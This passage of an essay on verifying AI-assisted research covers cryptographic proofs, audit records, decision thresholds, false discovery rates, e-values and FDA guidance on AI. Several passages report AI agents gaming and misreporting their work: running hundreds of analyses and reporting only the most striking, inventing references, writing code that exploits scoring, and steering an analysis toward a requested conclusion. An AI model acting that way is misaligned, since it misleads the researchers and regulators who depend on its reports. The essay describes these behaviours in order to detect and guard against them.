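The proof in the drug study shows that the team holds records matching the published root, and that running the published script on those records gives 14% and 26%. A claim about the drug can still be false in at least three ways.

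**Fabricated data.** A team can invent 2,000 patients, commit to them and produce a valid proof. Receipts help real patients discover that the team left them out, but they don't expose invented patients. It would help if each clinic committed to its own records before sending them, as the data providers do in *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025). The analysts then couldn't alter the records, although a clinic could still alter them before committing to them.

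**A badly chosen model.** Suppose 800 of the 1,000 treated patients had a mild illness, compared with 200 of the 1,000 untreated ones. If 10% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases return to hospital whether or not they take the drug, the script finds return rates of exactly 14% and 26%, even though the drug does nothing. A statistician could see from the published script that it ignores severity. Without seeing the data, the statistician could then ask the team to run a robustness check that compares mild cases with mild cases, and to prove the result from the same root.

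The root fixes the data but doesn't show how many scripts the team tried. An AI agent can run 300 versions of an analysis in an afternoon and prove only that it ran the one with the most striking result, which may be due to chance. Publishing the script before collecting the data prevents this, provided the team can't register 300 scripts and mention only one. Custodes, a system that Shahid and colleagues describe, keeps a log of encrypted statistical tests and certifies their results. Such a log includes only tests run through the system, so it works only if the team has no readable copy of the data.

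### Records without cryptography

A succinct proof links a script to its output, but not to the sentence in the paper that reports the result. Several groups have proposed records that add this link.

*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes Google's version, the chain of evidence. Every claim in a paper must link to a record that supports it, such as a line in an experiment's log or the code that ran. An automated audit reruns the code to check whether it reproduces the reported score, looks for code that exploits the scoring instead of solving the task, searches academic databases for every cited paper, and uses language models to compare the described method with the code.

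Google applied the audit to 75 AI-generated papers on five optimisation tasks. In papers from the worst earlier system, 21% of references were to papers that don't exist. Some papers described elaborate algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when the code used a simple rule of thumb. Google's own system invented no references, and reruns reproduced all its scores. Google designed both the system and the audit around the same requirements, so this result is less independent than it looks. The audit is still useful to people who run other systems, because anyone can confirm that a reference doesn't exist or that a score can't be reproduced.

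Eigner and colleagues proposed in November 2026 to freeze the list of claims before any tool runs. Each tool then works from the frozen wording, so that one misreading doesn't get copied. For statistics, the AI system writes all the code before any of it runs. Python and R must then compute the same fingerprint for the data file and produce matching results. A person states the claims at the start, reviews how the system interpreted them, decides what to do about every mismatch, and accepts or rejects the verdicts. A final report counts how often the person corrected the AI system and vice versa.

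Eigner and colleagues tested the mathematical part of the system on two claims with three tools, which took about a minute and a half. All three tools confirmed the first claim, that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The second was that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ is 0.37, which the system checked as both an exact and a rounded value. Two tools refuted the exact value and proved the rounded one, since the maximum is 1/e, or about 0.368. The third was inconclusive. The test shows that the system can separate the readings of an ambiguous claim, but it doesn't measure how often the system would catch a real mismatch. Eigner and colleagues didn't run the audit for mismatches or generate the final report, and they haven't evaluated the statistical tools. They also note that the same AI system wrote the input for all the tools, so one misreading of a claim could affect all three results.

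Another proposal from November 2026, *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026), uses Lean outside mathematics. In the proposed system, an AI agent proposes the assumptions behind a scientific conclusion and proves in Lean that the conclusion follows from them. A person then approves or rejects the assumptions and the wording of the conclusion, and the system records each decision.

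One of their test problems shows why a person needs to check the assumptions. Someone draws ten balls from a box of 50, all of them black, and wants the probability that the next ball is black. In similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a common choice of prior (the assumed spread of possible boxes), the answer is about 82% if the 0.1 describes the share of black balls in the boxes, and about 84% if it describes the underlying probability of black used to fill them. Lean would accept a correct derivation of either answer.

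Two agents, built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each solved four such problems, which also included predicting how a cup of coffee cools and estimating the fish population of a lake. All eight answers were correct. The person read between 16 and 97 lines per problem, about 13% of the Lean code overall, but had to review the work 27 times. One agent's lake model took two reviews and the other's took six. These are small problems, and a reviewer who already knows the answer can spot a strange assumption more easily than one facing a new result. Medvedev and colleagues acknowledge that wrong data or a wrong model would still give wrong results, and they expect reviewers to need fluency in Lean or a similar language.

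A team could edit any of these records afterwards to make its work look more orderly. Publishing a fingerprint of the record each time a human makes a decision would expose later changes and take almost no effort, but it wouldn't reveal analyses the team ran elsewhere and never recorded.

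## How sure to be before acting

Most checks leave some doubt. A survey result can replicate by luck, and a cryptographic proof can be valid even if the patients in the data were invented. So anyone who wants to use a result has to decide how much doubt to accept, which depends on what they would lose if the result were wrong.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a claim is true with probability p. Acting on it brings a gain B if it is true and a loss L if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting brings pB − (1 − p)L. This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, and rearranging gives

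p > L/(L + B).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Multiplying the gain and the loss by the same number leaves it unchanged, so it depends only on their ratio.

Suppose an AI system analyses a clinic's records and concludes that patients would miss fewer appointments if the clinic sent its reminders in the evening. If this is true, switching prevents 10 missed appointments a month, or 120 over a year. If it is false, switching causes 10 more missed appointments a month, but the clinic would notice after a month and switch back. The threshold is 10/(10 + 120), so the clinic should try evening reminders if the claim has more than about an 8% chance of being true. If a contract prevented the clinic from switching back for a year, a false claim would lead to 120 more missed appointments and the threshold would rise to 50%.

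Now suppose a drug occasionally causes a dangerous reaction, so a hospital keeps every patient overnight. An AI system reports that one patient is safe to go home. If the report is right, sending the patient home saves a night in hospital, but if it is wrong, the reaction may happen where nobody can treat it, which the hospital judges 99 times as bad as an unnecessary night. The hospital should therefore be at least 99% sure that the patient is safe before sending them home (99/(99 + 1)). If it sent home 100 patients who were each 95% likely to be safe, it would on average save 95 unnecessary nights and cause harm equivalent to 495 of them.

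The formula doesn't specify how to weigh a death against a night in hospital. It also compares only two options, though people can often check again before deciding.

### What a 5% error rate does not tell you

To use the threshold, people need the probability that a claim is true, which a statistical test doesn't supply. A test's significance level is how often it gives a positive result when there is no effect, and its power is how often it gives one when the effect is real. Harrell's *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* distinguishes the significance level from the chance that a positive result is false. At a significance level of 0.05, that chance can be far higher than 5%.

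Suppose researchers test 10,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and every test has 80% power. At the 0.05 significance level, they find 80 of the true ones, but 495 of the 9,900 false ones (5%) also pass. Only 80 of the 575 positive results are true. The table compares the 0.05 level with a stricter level and with a rule that requires two independent positive results.

| Evidence required | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Chance that a claim that passes is true |
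|---|---|---|---|
| One positive at 0.05 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| One positive at 0.005 | 80 | about 50 | 62% |
| Two positives at 0.05 | 64 | about 25 | 72% |

The base rate is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence, and the arithmetic is easiest with odds. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies the odds by the test's power divided by its significance level, here 0.8/0.05, or 16. The new odds are 16 to 99, which is a 14% chance of being true. If half the hypotheses had been true, the odds would have started at 1 to 1 and risen to 16 to 1, or 94%. A positive result at the 5% level therefore makes a claim about 95% likely only if it had about a 50% chance of being true beforehand.

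The same rule gives the amount of checking a claim needs. To move a claim from 1% to the hospital's 99%, the evidence has to multiply its odds by 9,801. Three positive results at the 0.05 level multiply them by 4,096, which gives 98%, and a fourth raises the probability well above 99%. The results have to be independent, because a second study prone to the same errors as the first adds much less evidence. For a matrix product, fourteen rounds of Freivalds' test would be enough, because a wrong product passes all of them at most one time in 16,384.

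### When AI tests thousands of hypotheses

Testing more hypotheses doesn't in itself make each positive result less reliable. If an AI system tests 100,000 hypotheses and 1% are true, 14% of the positive results are true, the same share as if it had tested 1,000. But 4,950 of the positive results are false, and exposing them takes money and laboratory time.

The share of tested hypotheses that are true will probably fall as well. People who can test only a few hypotheses choose the ones they find most plausible. An AI system that tests everything will include many that people would have skipped. If that share drops from 1% to 0.1%, only 1.6% of the positive results are true.

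A different problem is that running many analyses of one hypothesis makes a false positive more likely. If there is no effect and each of 20 independent analyses has a 5% chance of a positive result, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be positive. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same American health survey from 2017–2018. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. The agents could decide whom to include, which other factors to adjust for and how to measure depression, as long as their choices were defensible.

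Results are usually given with a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect. The first agent reported a relationship with a p-value of 0.0006, and the second reported none, with a p-value of 0.855. These results conflict less than the p-values suggest, although Fa and Culjak present them as conflicting conclusions. For a rise in vitamin D of 10 nanomoles per litre, the first agent estimated a drop of 0.045 points on a 27-point depression scale. The second agent's interval ran from a drop of 0.05 to a rise of 0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. Both analyses suggest that any relationship is tiny, which a reader who saw only "significant" or "not significant" would miss.

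Researchers who test many claims can limit the false discovery rate, the average share of false claims among those they accept. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a method for this in 1995. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with a limit that rises with its rank. For ten tests and a rate of 5%, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. Researchers then accept the claim with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every claim that has a smaller p-value.

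| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 |

If the other four p-values are all above 0.1, the researchers would accept five claims using this method and six without any correction. They would accept two using the older Bonferroni correction, which requires each p-value to be at most 0.05 divided by the number of tests.

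A stricter standard lets through fewer false claims, but also fewer true ones. In the example with 10,000 hypotheses, a false discovery rate of 5% would let through only about 11 of the 100 true claims and, on average, fewer than one false claim, assuming the test statistic follows a bell curve. Detecting the other true claims would take larger studies.

Someone who acts on every accepted claim gains more than they lose if the false discovery rate is below B/(L + B), which is one minus the decision threshold. A rate of 5% is low enough when the loss is less than 19 times the gain. The hospital would need a rate below 1%. Even then, the rate is an average over the list, and the claims that only just passed are less likely to be true than the others.

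### Evidence that can accumulate

An AI agent usually chooses each test after seeing the result of the last one. Ordinary p-values are not valid if researchers keep collecting data until the result is significant.

E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect. It can therefore reach 20 by luck at most one time in 20, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's protocol for human verifiers uses this kind of evidence. Researchers can multiply the e-values of successive tests and stop whenever they like, even if each result influenced the choice of the next test, provided that each new e-value still averages at most 1 given the earlier results.

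When an agent analyses the same data in many ways, the results are not independent, so their e-values can't be multiplied, but their average is still a valid e-value. Suppose an agent runs 300 analyses, and one has an e-value of 40 while the other 299 have 0.8. The average is 0.93, which is no evidence against the null hypothesis, so reporting only the 40 would be misleading.

This protection requires stronger evidence. One standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is to divide 1 by twice the square root of the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 then becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and reaching 20 takes a p-value of about 0.0006. The vitamin D result would just qualify if it were the only analysis tried, but an agent told to find a relationship may well have tried others.

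Fa and Culjak describe POPPER, a system of AI agents that uses e-values to try to refute hypotheses. It designs a series of tests that a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false, converts their p-values to e-values and combines them. It validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with PhD-level training, in much less time. But it works only with existing databases, and it once wrongly concluded that a gene had a regulatory role in a type of white blood cell. E-values limit errors from chance, but a bias in the data can still make every test point the same way, so Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's findings about nature as hypotheses until someone has tested them in an experiment.

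### Who should set the threshold

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't leave it to other people to weigh the consequences of error, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

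Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report how probable each one is and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions. The claim about evening reminders is worth acting on at a probability of 8% for a clinic that can switch back after a month, but only at 50% for one that can't, so no single threshold for accepting it suits both clinics.

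Rudner had already considered this answer and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey denied this, arguing that being 90% confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence. That seems right, but a version of Rudner's objection still holds, because a scientist has to settle many smaller questions before calculating any probability.

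Heather Douglas made this version of the argument in 2000, using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers had to choose a significance level and decide which tissue samples showed tumours. Too many false positives lead to unnecessary regulation, and too many false negatives leave people exposed to harm. Readers who see only the final probability can't undo these choices. An AI agent can make hundreds of such choices in an hour, possibly without anyone on the team knowing what they were.

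Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, rejects Rudner's starting point for a different reason, which is that a decision-maker doesn't have to accept one hypothesis when the evidence fits several. Researchers can instead report the range of conclusions that the data and credible assumptions allow. For vitamin D, the range covering both agents' intervals runs from a drop of about 0.07 points to a rise of 0.06, which is more useful to a doctor than either agent's verdict.

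Manski also objects to the usual error rates in medical trials, a 5% chance of a false positive and a 10–20% chance of missing a real benefit. Nothing in the theory of testing justifies these numbers, and they don't depend on how much patients lose from each mistake. Manski would instead multiply the probability of each mistake by the size of the loss, and calls the result regret. If either mistake would lower patients' health by 10 points, a trial with error rates of 5% and 20% has a regret of 0.5 points when the new treatment is worse and 2 points when it is better. Those error rates therefore make sense if adopting a bad treatment is about four times as harmful as missing a good one.

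Many philosophers of science now hold that serious social harms should influence standards of evidence, an argument that *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) summarises. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) suggests that moral considerations might also affect how much evidence an AI system needs before it may hold a given degree of confidence. In practice, this could lead to the stakes being counted twice, for example if an AI system lowers its stated probability because a mistake would be serious and a doctor then applies a high threshold for the same reason. It seems better for the system to report the probability as accurately as it can, along with the choices that affected it, and for the doctor to apply the threshold.

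### Thresholds in use

Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only at five sigma, meaning the signal is five standard deviations above what they would expect without a new particle. Chance alone would produce such a signal about once in 3.5 million tries. The threshold is this high partly because physicists search in many places at once and many weaker signals have disappeared as more data came in.

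In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed lowering the usual significance level from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, and calling results between the two "suggestive". To keep 80% power, a study would need about 70% more participants. Daniël Lakens and many co-authors replied that researchers should choose and justify a level for each study.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commonly uses a significance level of 0.025, counting only false positives in the drug's favour, and used to expect two successful trials by default. The table gives the base rate at which a positive result is 95% likely to be true, assuming 80% power.

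| Rule | A positive result multiplies the odds by | Base rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 54% |
| 0.005 | 160 | 11% |
| One drug trial at 0.025 | 32 | 37% |
| Two drug trials at 0.025 | 1,024 | 1.8% |
| Five sigma | about 2.8 million | about 1 in 150,000 |

Particle physics has the strictest rule, requiring five sigma to claim a discovery, even though its mistakes are the least likely to hurt anyone. The rule makes more sense as a response to how rarely proposed new effects turn out to be real than as a response to high stakes. It also protects only against chance. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos travelling faster than light at about six sigma, and the cause turned out to be largely a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

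In June 2026 the FDA issued a revised draft guidance that shifts the focus from two trials to one trial with confirmatory evidence, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), states that the right significance level for a single trial depends on how probable it was, before the trial, that the drug works. When that probability is low, for example because scientists don't understand the disease well, 0.025 may not be strict enough. A drug with greater risks may also need a larger and more certain benefit. The probability that the drug works and its risks correspond to the base rate and the loss in the threshold formula, but the draft doesn't give numbers for either.

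Someone has to choose the prior probability that a drug works, and a drug company has a reason to want it to be high. In January 2026 the FDA published a draft on Bayesian methods, which combine earlier information with the data from a trial. Sander Greenland, an emeritus professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, worries that these methods could let researchers steer their results, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026).

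As a safeguard, Oke (2026) recommends in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them* translating the prior into imaginary patients. Suppose 45% of patients recover without a drug, and 20 of the 50 patients who take it in a trial recover, or 40%. A company's prior might be equivalent to 100 earlier patients, 60 of whom recovered. Adding these to the trial gives 80 recoveries in 150 patients, or 53%, which makes the drug look helpful. Once readers know that the prior counts for twice as much as the trial, they can ask what evidence it is based on. Oke also recommends publishing an analysis that leaves the prior out.

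### The FDA's framework for AI evidence

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a way to decide how much evidence an AI model needs when its output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) has seven steps:

1. Define the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role and what other evidence people will use.
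3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its role.

The risk in the third step depends on how much the model influences the answer and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one FDA example, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The model's influence is high and a wrong decision would be serious, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks images of Drug B vials for the right volume. A mistake could lead to wrong doses, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence low and the risk medium.

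The second rating depends on the kind of error. Measuring a sample will catch a machine that underfills every vial but will probably miss a single bad vial. If the model also misses that vial, nothing else is likely to catch it.

The FDA expects stricter performance criteria for riskier models but doesn't set a single standard for all of them. Its framework also leaves out AI used to discover drugs, where later laboratory tests and trials can catch a bad candidate.

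The framework is still a draft. It was unfinished more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025 (Henderson 2026, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*), and FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version from January to 20 October 2026. Marty Makary, the commissioner who had promoted AI at the agency, has left, as has its chief AI officer. The acting commissioner calls AI a top priority, but the departures have made the pace of the work uncertain (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Drug companies are using AI without waiting for a final version, and the FDA handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023 (FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*).

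The FDA applies a simpler rule in drug manufacturing. In April 2026 it told a company that had used AI to write specifications and production records that an authorised person must review and clear any output from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the questions of how much review this requires and whether a more reliable tool would need less. The rule is easy to state and enforce, but it treats a formatting change and a dosing instruction alike. A person who must clear hundreds of outputs a day may also stop reading them carefully.

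### Catastrophic losses and unknown probabilities

Suppose a human-AI team designs a bacterium that digests plastic and concludes that it would be safe to release into the sea. If the harm from a mistake would be a million times as large as the benefit, releasing it is worthwhile only if the conclusion is more than 99.9999% likely to be true. Nobody can tell by judgement whether a claim like this is 99.99% or 99.9999% likely to be true.

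Calculating the risk doesn't settle whether to act, because the calculation may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about arguments that particle colliders are safe. Suppose the team calculates a one in a billion chance of disaster. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Checking the argument for flaws would help much more than refining the calculation, and the check needs people who didn't build the argument.

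Refusing to act can also be dangerous. Suppose a pandemic vaccine would save 100,000 lives if it works as claimed and cause 1,000 deaths if it doesn't. Using it would save lives on average if the chance that it works is above about 1%, so waiting for 99% certainty could be catastrophic.

When nobody can give a credible probability, Manski recommends minimizing the largest possible regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best one in hindsight. Suppose the standard treatment for a disease cures 60% of patients, and a new one cures somewhere between 40% and 90%. A hospital that looks only at the worst outcome would keep the standard treatment. But its cure rate could then be 30 percentage points lower than if it had switched, whereas switching everyone could lower the rate by at most 20 points. Giving the new treatment to 60% of patients limits the possible regret to 12 points.

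When a new treatment could bring a gain B or a loss L, the same method gives it to a share B/(L + B) of patients, which is 1% if the loss is 99 times the gain. The method requires no estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, but it assumes that treating 1% of patients causes 1% of the harm of treating everyone. That doesn't hold for a bacterium that multiplies, because releasing it in one bay may have the same effect as releasing it everywhere.

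### What a first stage can do

Acting on a small scale doesn't by itself reduce how sure people need to be, because it shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion. Starting small helps if people learn something from the first stage and can then stop.

Suppose a group of hospitals considers a rule, written by an AI system, for sending patients home early, and the loss from a bad rule is 99 times the gain from a good one. The group first tries the rule on 1% of patients. If the trial shows that the rule is bad, the group stops, having lost 0.99 times what a good rule would gain; otherwise it extends the rule to everyone. When the trial always exposes a bad rule, the group needs to be only about 50% sure that the rule is good before starting, instead of 99%. The table shows what happens when the trial exposes only some bad rules, assuming that it never rejects a good one.

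| Chance that the first stage exposes a bad rule | Threshold for starting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 95% | 85% |
| 100% | 50% |

A first stage that misses half of the bad rules is hardly better than no first stage, and rare harms are easy to miss. If a rule kills one patient in 1,000, a trial with 300 patients has a 74% chance of recording no deaths from it. A trial would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of recording at least one.

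The same calculation applies to a proposal from the FDA's medical devices centre, which in August 2026 asked for comments on whether to accept more uncertainty before releasing devices that use generative AI, in return for more monitoring afterwards (Mintz, *FDA In Flux*, 2026). The monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests and clinicians reviewing samples of the output. The exchange is reasonable for errors that show up quickly, such as a wrong summary of a patient's record. It is much riskier for advice whose harm appears years later, or only in a few patients whom the samples would probably miss.

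The plastic-eating bacterium doesn't meet the conditions for a useful first stage, because nobody could recall it once it was released. The team could change the plan, for example by keeping the bacterium in sealed tanks on land, or by engineering it to need a nutrient that doesn't occur in the sea. The claim to verify would then be that the tanks don't leak, or that the bacterium dies without the nutrient. A laboratory can test either claim, and others can repeat the test before anything reaches the water.
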